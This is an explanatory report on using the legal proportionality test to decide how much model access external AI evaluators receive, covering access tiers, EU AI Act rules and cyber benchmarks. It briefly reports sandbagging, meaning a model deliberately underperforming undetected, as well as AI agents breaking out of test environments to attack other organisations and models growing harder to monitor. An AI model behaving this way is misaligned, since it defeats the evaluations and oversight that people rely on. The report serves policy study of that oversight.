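# Using the legal proportionality test to decide how much access external AI evaluators get

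## Evaluator access and the four steps of proportionality

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, test them for dangers such as skill at hacking or a tendency to deceive the people who run them. External evaluators now do some of this testing too. An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. The provider is the company that develops the model and controls access to it, so what an evaluator can find out depends largely on the access the provider gives. The two tend to disagree about how much access is enough, and someone has to settle the question. The evaluator asks to look inside the model, while the provider offers an interface, usually called an API, through which the evaluator can send questions and read the answers.

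There is no agreed way to decide how much access external evaluators should get. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an unresolved tug-of-war between auditors who want more access and companies that resist. Most outside evaluations have so far run through an API, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In 2026, however, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the pledge.

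When a government interferes with something the law protects, such as a trade, a home or a private letter, judges in many countries ask whether the interference is proportionate. They check that the measure has a legitimate aim, that it helps to achieve that aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the harm is not out of proportion to the benefit. A request to look inside a company's model is also an interference, at least from the company's side, and it too has an aim, alternatives and harms. How far the four steps can guide the choice of access depends first on what an evaluator can ask for.

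### What an evaluator can ask for

A large language model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. The provider sets them by running the model on training data (text, code, images) and adjusting them to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by undoing its safety training.

While the model processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations. It then assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Engineers work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, partly because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of those of its parts. An evaluator who has them can therefore calculate that a particular harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, without asking the question a million times. Gradients measure how much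 a small change in a weight or an input would change a chosen output. Developers use them to train models, and evaluators can use them, instead of guessing, to search for an input that breaks a model's safeguards.

The usual names for degrees of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI models and adds its own category, outside-the-box access, for what an evaluator can learn from material around the model.

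| Access | What the evaluator works with | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions, manual attacks, attacks developed on other models |
| Grey-box | A limited part of the internals, such as log-probabilities | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, further training | Gradient-based attacks, attacks on the activations themselves, study of the model's inner mechanisms |
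| Outside-the-box | Documentation, source code, training data, the provider's own test results | Checks on the data and on the way the provider built and tested the model |

The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is less clear than the table suggests. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen examples) as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box access. On that wider reading, grey-box access means limited access to internals or fine-tuning. Unless a contract for "grey-box access" lists the permitted methods, it may therefore be unclear whether the evaluator can fine-tune the model.

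Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator may run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. It matters because people on both sides often talk as though studying a model's internals were the same as copying its weights.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They hold that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit because it yields evidence about the system that people will use. Training data alone does not, because developers can produce many different models from the same data. Their position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box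 tests have blind spots, including the developers' intentions and practices. The two papers disagree about how often evaluators need more than black-box access. Cen and Alur think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues argue that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its answers alone.

### Documents and time

A model may decline to explain how to culture a pathogen because it lacks the knowledge, or because the provider told it to decline in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. The answer looks the same either way. An evaluator who can read the system prompt, a page of text, has a good chance of telling which reason applies without access to the model's activations.

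Charnock and colleagues' paper on dangerous capabilities splits access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the provider's internal tests and its safety measures. For each of these, a provider can disclose anything from a short list to full records. Disclosing documents is not always the less intrusive option. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure, the recipe a company uses to make its models, arguably the most valuable intellectual property an auditor might see.

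The length of access is easier to measure. Under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had one week. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests, and mostly find obvious problems. A provider that gives evaluators access to a model's activations for only three days has therefore probably granted less than it seems. Longer access causes delay, and the provider may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

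Goyal and colleagues add two more resources, the number of queries an evaluator may make and the computing power available for analysing the results. Employee-like access, as Charnock and colleagues use the phrase in the paper on embedded assessments, goes further still and includes interviews with staff and a view of the company's live systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contains the reason evaluators most often give for wanting it: some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and depend on its monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. (Apollo is an evaluator and has a stake in the answer. The point about timing holds regardless.)

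### The interests on each side

The main reason to grant access is to detect danger. With more access, evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities and raise fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms also benefit the provider, though providers seldom mention this. The other reason is public trust. A company that reports its own results can pick the runs that went well, while an outsider with steady access to the same model can repeat the runs. The informational value of an evaluation, or of a form of access, is how much the evaluator learns from it about the risk in question.

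This must be weighed against the burden of access, which includes money, staff time, delay, lost secrecy and security risk for the provider and others. Trade secrets come up first in most disputes. The worry has a basis, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets.

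Security is a separate concern, though the two are often raised together. A thief who obtains the weights has the whole model. A leaked list of ways to get past a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it, and so would a dishonest evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses. The public suffers along with the company if somebody steals a dangerous model, so public safety is a reason to limit access as well as a reason to grant it.

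Access can also affect people who take no part in the negotiation, because training data can include their personal information. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can extract some training data even through an ordinary API, so every level of access carries some risk. For providers, staff time may be the most common burden, because someone has to draft contracts, vet visitors, build secure tools and answer questions, and the people who can do this usually have other work.

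Charnock and colleagues also mention companies' fear that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or legally awkward. This interest is real, but it deserves little weight as a reason for keeping evaluators out, since uncovering such things is part of what an evaluation is for. Charnock and colleagues would let a provider redact sensitive information from a report, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

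### The four steps

Take a landlord who wants to enter a tenant's flat because water is dripping into the flat below.

The landlord needs a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose that the law allows, such as finding the leak rather than satisfying curiosity about how the tenant lives. Canadian courts are stricter and require a "pressing and substantial" objective. *Section 1*, Department of Justice Canada's guide to the case law, explains that the government must also define the objective precisely and may not simply redescribe the means, so "to get into the flat" would not count as an aim.

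Suitability means that the measure helps achieve its aim. If the aim is to find a leak, opening the panel behind the bath may help, but reading the tenant's letters will not. This step is normally easy to pass. In Canada, the government only has to show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further the aim.

Under necessity, the landlord has to consider whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. If a plumber can trace the leak from the stairwell with a moisture meter, nobody should take up the bathroom floor. But if the meter only narrows the search to two rooms, it doesn't work equally well, so on a strict reading it doesn't make taking up the floor unnecessary. Canadian courts read the step a little differently. They can count a milder measure even if it serves the objective somewhat less fully, provided it does so "in a real and substantial manner".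 The difference could be large for access to AI models, because evaluators will often learn somewhat less from the milder option.

The last step is balancing, also called proportionality in the strict sense. Suppose the landlord can find the leak only by taking up the floor, but the leak is a cupful a week and the tenant would lose the bathroom for a month. The landlord has a proper aim, a method that works and no less harmful alternative, but should still leave the floor alone because the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. The Department of Justice Canada notes that this is the only step at which judges take full account of how badly a measure hurts the people it affects.

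### Where the test comes from

Proportionality began as a limit on the police in the late nineteenth century, when Prussian administrative courts started to annul police orders that went further than the danger required. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied it to legislation in the Pharmacy judgment (BVerfG, 1958). The court struck down a Bavarian statute that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not undermine the business of nearby pharmacies. It called for "careful balancing" of the individual's freedom against the interests of the community, and required the legislator always to choose the form of interference that restricts the right least.

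The court also ranked the possible restrictions by severity. Rules about how to run a pharmacy need only sensible reasons. Rules about training must not be out of proportion to the goal of competent practice. A cap on the number of pharmacies, which excludes even people who meet every requirement, is justified only by a proven or highly probable serious danger to a very important interest. The legislator may move to a more severe type of restriction only after showing that the type below it would very probably not be enough. Tiers of model access are structured in much the same way.

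Canada's version of the proportionality test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes* (28 February 1986). Under the drug law of the time, a person caught in possession had to prove that he did not mean to sell. The court struck down the provision because it breached the presumption of innocence, and set out the test that Canadian judges still use. The test requires an important objective, a rational connection between the limit and that objective, minimal impairment of the right, and proportionate effects. The party defending the limit, generally the government, has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, with evidence where evidence exists.

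The standard formula in EU law appears in the European Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as Fedesa. A prohibition must be appropriate and necessary for objectives legitimately pursued. Where several appropriate measures exist, the authority must choose the least onerous, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. *Principle of Proportionality* (Max-EuP 2012) recounts that the court had already used nearly the same words in Schräder.

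In Fedesa, the challengers argued that a ban on giving five hormones to farm animals failed each of the last three steps. They said that the ban was unworkable and would create a black market, that informing consumers would be enough, and that traders would lose too much money. The European Court of Justice rejected all three arguments. It dismissed the third in a single sentence, saying the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses for some traders. The court had already said that it would annul a measure in agricultural policy only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". Lawyers call this deference, which means that a court accepts another body's judgment on a question the court could have decided itself.

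### A limit on the state and an aid to decisions

In all of these cases, a court reviewed a public authority's measure, and a measure that failed the test was unlawful. The test can apply to AI models in the same way when a public body compels access, as the European Commission may under the AI Act.

In most evaluations, an evaluator and a provider either sign a contract or don't, and neither interferes with the other's rights in a way that a constitutional court would recognise. Anthropic and OpenAI are also American companies, and the Department of Justice Canada observes that the United States Bill of Rights has no clause comparable to the one on which the Canadian test rests. Private parties can still adopt the four steps as a decision aid, and they are free to change them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites several existing proposals for matching the depth of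 access to the size of the risk. The four steps would add an explicit search for milder alternatives and a consideration of the drawbacks.

In court, whoever intrudes has to justify the intrusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to the reverse for embedded assessments. They say evaluators should get any further information they request unless the provider has a specific reason to refuse, which the provider should then share with them. The four steps don't determine which side has to justify itself in a private agreement, so the parties have to choose, preferably before the first dispute. When evidence about risks and benefits is thin, the side that has to justify itself will usually lose.

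## What current law says about how much access to give

When the European Commission orders a provider to give access to a model, it must state its reasons, so the Commission, not the provider, has to justify itself. EU law also lists what the Commission may demand, up to and including the model's weights. Most other access depends on what the evaluator and the provider agree.

### When the Commission can evaluate a model

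The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 92* has the current wording. The power covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include those behind well-known chatbots. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate one for either of two purposes, after consulting a board of member state representatives.

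One purpose of an evaluation is to check whether the provider complies with the Act. The AI Office may evaluate a model for this purpose only if the information it has gathered under Article 91, which lets it demand documents and answers, is insufficient. This is close to the necessity step of the proportionality test, because the office has to consider whether that information is enough before it evaluates the model.

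The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The most likely trigger is an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. For these investigations, Article 92 doesn't require that documents come first. This difference makes some sense, because documents can show whether a provider followed a procedure but may omit a dangerous ability that the provider hasn't noticed.

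The Commission can carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

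The more broadly the Commission words the purpose of its request, the easier it is to justify more access. Almost any request will fit the purpose "to assess systemic risk", but the Commission will struggle to explain why it needs all the training data to measure a model's skill at hacking.

Before requesting access, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. A provider with good records could use the dialogue to persuade the office to request less access than it had planned, but the office decides whether the dialogue takes place.

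### What the Commission can demand

Article 92 doesn't explain which technical means are "appropriate". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (the Implementing Regulation), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The main rule, in Article 2, is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can cover:

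- an API
- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction with the model

It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". That is only an example, because the same sentence contains the words "not limited to".

The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A query limit that made a two-day test take a month would probably break this rule. The Commission can also set minimum speeds in advance, and it can require the provider to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

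In each decision, the Commission must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It could therefore order a provider to let experts work with the weights on the provider's own computers, without taking a copy. This would be the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. The wording also seems broad enough to let the Commission demand a copy. The Implementing Regulation does not favor either option, although handing over a copy creates a much greater security risk for the provider.

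If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ties to providers, including any contracts during at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess their information security before appointing them. The experts declare their interests and commit to confidentiality, and the Commission may dismiss any expert who fails to protect business secrets.

### Which of the four steps are in the text

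According to recital 1 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must specify the means and conditions of access in order to "ensure proportionality". Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU law, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it but don't create obligations on their own. Precise requests help because a provider can dispute them item by item, but a precise request can still be excessive.

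Article 2 itself covers suitability. The Fedesa formula requires a measure to be "appropriate and necessary", where "appropriate" means that the measure helps to achieve its aim. Article 2 uses only "appropriate" as its general limit on access. "Necessary" appears later, in the provider's duty to open all the elements of the model that are necessary for the evaluation. A provider might argue that this duty also allows it to withhold anything unnecessary, but the text doesn't settle the point.

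Article 78(2) of the AI Act provides a firmer basis for necessity. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of computer, communications and internet companies, pointed out that it limits the AI Office to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for exercising its powers. That standard would be demanding if it applied to every form of access, but the chance to run experiments on a model may not count as "data".

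Article 2 has no balancing step that requires the Commission to ask whether the harm from a given kind of access is out of proportion to the benefit to the evaluation. The regulation's drafters knew how to write such a step, because they included one in Article 8(4), on access to the Commission's file.

Suppose the Commission intends to fine one provider, and its evidence includes another company's description of its server security. The accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file under strict confidentiality terms. In exceptional circumstances, though, the Commission may withhold an individual document if the likely harm to the company that supplied it "would, on balance, outweigh" the document's importance for the accused provider's defence.

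When the Commission sets a time limit, Article 13 imposes a weaker duty, which is to have due regard to "all the interests concerned". A provider that has to open its weights within ten days can therefore insist that the Commission consider its interests when choosing ten days instead of twenty. The Implementing Regulation has no matching provision on whether to demand the weights.

The gap matters less in court, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and binds the Commission whether or not a regulation repeats it. A provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision, and the judges could apply every step of the test, as they have done with regulators' demands for information in other fields. However, bringing a case doesn't by itself suspend the order, and a judgment that arrives after the experts have seen the weights cannot undo the disclosure. The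 missing step therefore matters most inside the Commission, where officials drafting a request have written instructions to match the access to the objective but not to ask whether the access is worth the harm.

### The consultation on the draft

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the draft listed much the same kinds of access as the final text. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to rely on documents first and then an API, with any deeper access as a last resort. Article 92 already puts documents first for compliance checks, but it doesn't require this for investigations of systemic risk.

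BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to remove weights from the list. It argued that weights are a target for foreign states and organised crime, that regulators otherwise expect developers to guard them closely, and that if the EU can compel access, governments with weaker legal protections may demand the same. BSA also argued that the AI Office could fully achieve its objectives with a monitored API, joint testing, or a secure environment in which the developer keeps custody of the weights.

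This last argument is about necessity, one of the four steps, and it would be decisive if it were true. But BSA gives no example of a risk assessment in which the milder methods were enough.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the list. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argues on its behalf that tests through an API miss some systemic risks. His main example is a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately done badly without METR noticing. Uuk concludes that METR would have needed access to the model's internal reasoning to detect this.

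The example is good evidence that ordinary API access can be too little. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need access to weights, because a provider can show them the reasoning a model writes out before it answers without giving them the weights. BSA's secure environment might satisfy Uuk if evaluators could study the weights and activations inside it, since much of the disagreement over weights is about who holds them.

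The two sides also disagreed about logging. Uuk welcomed the power to switch it off, since a provider that can watch the Commission's tests could adapt the model to them. BSA replied that without logs a provider can't verify that the evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that switching off logs conflicts with the provider's duty under the AI Act to keep its models secure. Both concerns are reasonable. BSA suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol. If a neutral party kept the logs sealed until the evaluation ended, the provider could check for misuse afterwards without learning about the tests in time to adapt the model to them.

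| Point | Draft, March 2026 | What respondents wanted | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limit on access | No necessity test, according to BSA | BSA: only "necessary and proportionate" access | Access "appropriate to the objectives" |
| Weights | Included | BSA: remove | Included |
| Employee-level access | Included | BSA: remove | Included |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | BSA and CCIA Europe: delete this power; Uuk: keep it | Provider may have to disable it |
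| Dialogue before a request | Not mentioned | BSA: make it compulsory | Still optional under Article 92 |
| Choice of experts | No formal way for providers to object | CCIA Europe: let providers object | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| Length of evaluations | Left to the Commission | Uuk: match it to the model's complexity and risk | Left to the Commission |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |

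The Commission made concessions on procedure but very few on the depth of access. The sentence that ties access to the objectives of the evaluation appears to be its response to complaints like BSA's, though it is a narrower response than the critics wanted. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association that PPC Land quotes, had also proposed the words "necessary and proportionate", so the Commission saw this fuller wording more than once and chose different wording.

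BSA pointed out that many providers rent servers from cloud companies, and that a model with openly published weights may be running in thousands of places that its developer doesn't control. It asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls, but the final text has no such limit. The Commission also didn't adopt Uuk's request for an explicit right to test versions of a model without safety measures, although the open-ended list probably allows such tests.

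### No access decision yet

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office's questions also cover reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

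By early December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No decision ordering access to a model has become public, so providers have nothing yet to challenge in court.

Formal proceedings against the two companies may open in December or January, but the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to use its evaluation powers before then. The Future Society and other civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support moving from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines and removal from the market. The Commission has not yet made an access decision, so there is no case showing what "appropriate to the objectives" means.

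### The Code and the three access levels

Evaluators who work for the Commission will probably remain a minority. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models themselves, and under the Code they also bring in independent external evaluators. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter contains two main exceptions. A provider can do without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the provider has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

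Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission decides what access is "appropriate" and the provider has to comply. The Code also calls for external evaluators to get "appropriate" access, but the provider first judges what that means, usually for an evaluator it has chosen itself, and the AI Office may question that judgment later. BSA reads the Code as allowing a provider to offer an API, testing on its premises, or secure hardware, with no duty to give access to the weights.

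Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on dangerous capability evaluations, object that the Code leaves "appropriate access" unexplained. They propose three access levels, which they believe correspond to the different standards in the Code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

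At AL1, an evaluator learns little about how the provider built or tested the model. Evaluators get much more background at AL2, and the fullest account of the model and its development at AL3.

These levels would make contracts and published reports easier to compare. A reader who sees that an evaluation took place at AL1 would know that the evaluator couldn't have looked for hidden knowledge in the activations. But Charnock and colleagues present the levels as descriptions, so they don't establish which level an evaluation needs.

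The access levels are also fixed tiers in which access to the model and information about it increase together, but some evaluations need a lot of one and little of the other. To learn the reason for a refusal, as in the pathogen example, an evaluator may need the system prompt and the provider's own test results, but only ordinary access to the model. AL1 would provide too little information, and AL3 would unnecessarily give access to the weights. Conversely, an evaluator searching the activations for signs of deception may not need the training records.

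A proportionality test starts from the question the evaluator wants to answer and can treat each item separately. The levels could still be a starting point, particularly if the parties borrowed a rule from the Pharmacy judgment and moved up a level only after showing that the level below was very probably not enough.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. A good score wouldn't entitle an evaluator to any particular access, but it might make a refusal harder to defend, since the provider could no longer say it doesn't know whether the evaluator is competent.

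### Access by agreement

In the United States, the current federal push for outside scrutiny relies on promises. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to negotiate access before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

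Embedded evaluation, which gives evaluators employee-like access for an extended period, also rests on contracts, such as those OpenAI signed in November. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the subject in January 2027. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the office asks experts what access would be appropriate for different assessments. Its examples include training data, monitoring systems, incident records and models that the provider uses only internally. It also asks how long access should last, how an evaluator could widen the scope during an evaluation, and when a provider may redact a report.

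These questions are fairly basic, even though the office asking them can already order a provider to grant all the access the provider's own employees have. The practice is new, and few people have experience with it. Still, the questions suggest that employee-like access is not yet a standard package that one party can request and the other supply.

A court can enforce the terms of such a contract, but it won't normally ask whether the evaluator should have received more access or whether the provider gave up too much. An evaluator who finds the terms too narrow can negotiate, accept them and disclose the limits if the contract allows, or turn the work down.

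The provider can also decline, and it usually loses less by doing so, because it can look for another evaluator while the evaluator can't get the same model elsewhere. This freedom is limited in the EU because the Commission can send its own experts under Article 92 if a provider's evidence of compliance leaves too many questions unanswered.

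## A 2026 proposal to judge AI evaluations by proportionality

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a three-page article in *Science*, is the closest thing yet to a published method for applying the proportionality test to AI evaluations. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much testing a regulator may require before the burden on the provider becomes excessive. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The others come from universities, research institutes and organisations that test models.

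They wrote in a personal capacity, and the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), a notice announcing the article, says that the article doesn't commit the AI Office. A provider therefore can't hold the office to it, though it probably reflects how some of the officials think.

The article is about evaluations that the law requires providers to carry out, not about access for outsiders. The two topics overlap because the access an evaluation needs is part of the burden it imposes.

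### What each step asks

Mougan and colleagues use three steps instead of four because they treat the legitimate aim as part of suitability. An evaluation is suitable if its informational value reaches a minimum level, and they suggest four criteria for judging whether it does.

The evaluation should be realistic. Real attackers face messy data and missing information, so a test of hacking skill should include both. It should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences between models, which it can't do if they all get full marks or all get zero. It should be specific, meaning that it measures something relevant to the risk, such as a skill an attacker would need at some stage of an attack. And it should be rigorous, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure and gives similar results when repeated. All four are matters of degree, and the article sets no minimum for any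 of them.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden covers the resources needed to develop and run the evaluation, and its intrusiveness, meaning how much it interferes with the provider's business, the model's infrastructure or its users.

Balancing means checking whether the burden of a single evaluation is clearly out of proportion to its informational value. This depends on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the evaluators are in that estimate, how large the provider is, and whether the provider caused the difficulty itself. If a company never built a secure way for outsiders to work with its model, the cost of building one in a hurry would presumably count for little. Because only a clear imbalance counts, the regulator has some latitude, as regulators usually do when EU courts review complex technical decisions.

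### The burden–effectiveness graph

The article illustrates the test with a graph of effectiveness and burden. Each curve stands for an evaluation method, and each point on a curve is one way of using that method, for example with more test questions or better tools for the model.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network. It can choose from four evaluations and has set the minimum informational value at 30. All scores in this example are invented and use a scale from 0 to 100.

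| Evaluation | Burden | Informational value | Survives necessity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Short quiz through an API | 10 | 35 | Yes |
| B. Long quiz through an API, marked by experts | 40 | 50 | No |
| C. Practice attacks on a test network, through an API | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| D. The same practice attacks after fine-tuning the model | 70 | 75 | Yes |

All four evaluations are suitable. B fails the necessity step because the regulator would learn more from C, at less burden to the provider. In economic terms, C dominates B. The evaluations that no other dominates, here A, C and D, form the Pareto frontier. Among these, the regulator can learn more only by imposing a greater burden.

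"Necessary" therefore has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. The short quiz is necessary only in the sense that no less burdensome method would provide as much information.

The regulator still has to choose between A, C and D in the balancing step. Moving from A to C adds 25 points of information and 20 points of burden, while moving from C to D adds 15 points of information and 40 of burden. Whether those last 15 points justify the extra burden depends on the model. C may be enough for a model that is weaker than others already on sale. If early signs suggest unusual hacking skill, D is easier to justify.

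Real scores would be less certain than these. If the 60 and the 75 could each be wrong by ten points, the regulator couldn't be sure that D is more informative than C. Mougan and colleagues would let the regulator treat two evaluations as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible, in which case only the less burdensome one is necessary. Deciding what is negligible can require a value judgment, so such judgments can enter the test before the balancing step.

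They also warn that no single number can capture informational value. For example, if the long quiz covered kinds of attack that the practice network left out, C would no longer dominate B, so B would return to the frontier.

### Three tests of hacking skill

The article applies the test to one scenario, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method.

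The simplest of the three, from *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024), uses a version of the web server Nginx in which competition organisers had planted 14 flaws. Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article. The model receives the files that contain the flaw and has up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggers it. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to manage a real attack. Success is weaker evidence that it could, because a real attacker has to find the right file first.

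For *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which people had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. A model has to find, exploit or repair the flaws. The best scores at the time were 12.5% for finding, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for repairing. Scoring these tasks separately can show where a model gets stuck. Adding a system or task to the benchmark can take tens of hours.

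*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. In the main task, the model reads a description of a flaw and writes an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. A full run cost about $3,000. Evaluators with less money can use a random subset of 300 tasks.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three methods pass the necessity step. HonestCyberEval gives a rough answer for the least money and effort. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work, and CyberGym is the most statistically reliable and apparently the most expensive. A method would fail this step only if another provided as much information for less at every point on the curve, and in their view none does. The regulator therefore has to choose among the three by balancing. Mougan and colleagues don't make that choice, because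 it would depend on the model and the evidence available.

This ranking rests on descriptions of the benchmarks rather than measurements of their burden, and the published costs make it less clear. Ristea and Mavroudis spent $8.47 to run HonestCyberEval on OpenAI's o3-mini and $327.46 to run it on GPT-4.5-preview, which solved fewer tasks. CyberGym cost roughly $2 per task, so a sample of 50 tasks would cost about $100, well within that range. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate, but so does HonestCyberEval. HonestCyberEval might therefore lose its place on the frontier for some models, especially if the evaluator has already set up CyberGym.

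The article also describes CyberGym as highly realistic in testing discovery and exploitation from start to finish, which is generous because the main task gives the model a description of the flaw to look for. In an open-ended version without the description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the target flaws. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), who include several of CyberGym's developers, argue in *CyberGym-E2E* that existing benchmarks miss the full process from discovery to repair. Their new benchmark covers that process with 920 flaws.

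CyberGym is also limited to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. BountyBench has far fewer security flaws but covers nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of security risks. Each is more informative in some respect, which is a better reason to keep both than their difference in cost.

Models have since become too capable for much of the case study. OpenAI's o1-preview had already solved 13 of HonestCyberEval's 14 tasks. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of CyberGym's scale. Epoch AI also reported that the best models had saturated every benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code.

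Newer tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a new version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months.

A test on which every strong model gets nearly full marks is no longer sensitive. For the strongest models, HonestCyberEval and CyberGym's main task would now probably fail the suitability step, before reaching necessity. They could still be useful for weaker models. A regulator would have to redraw the frontier for each new generation, and any fixed list of approved tests would soon be out of date.

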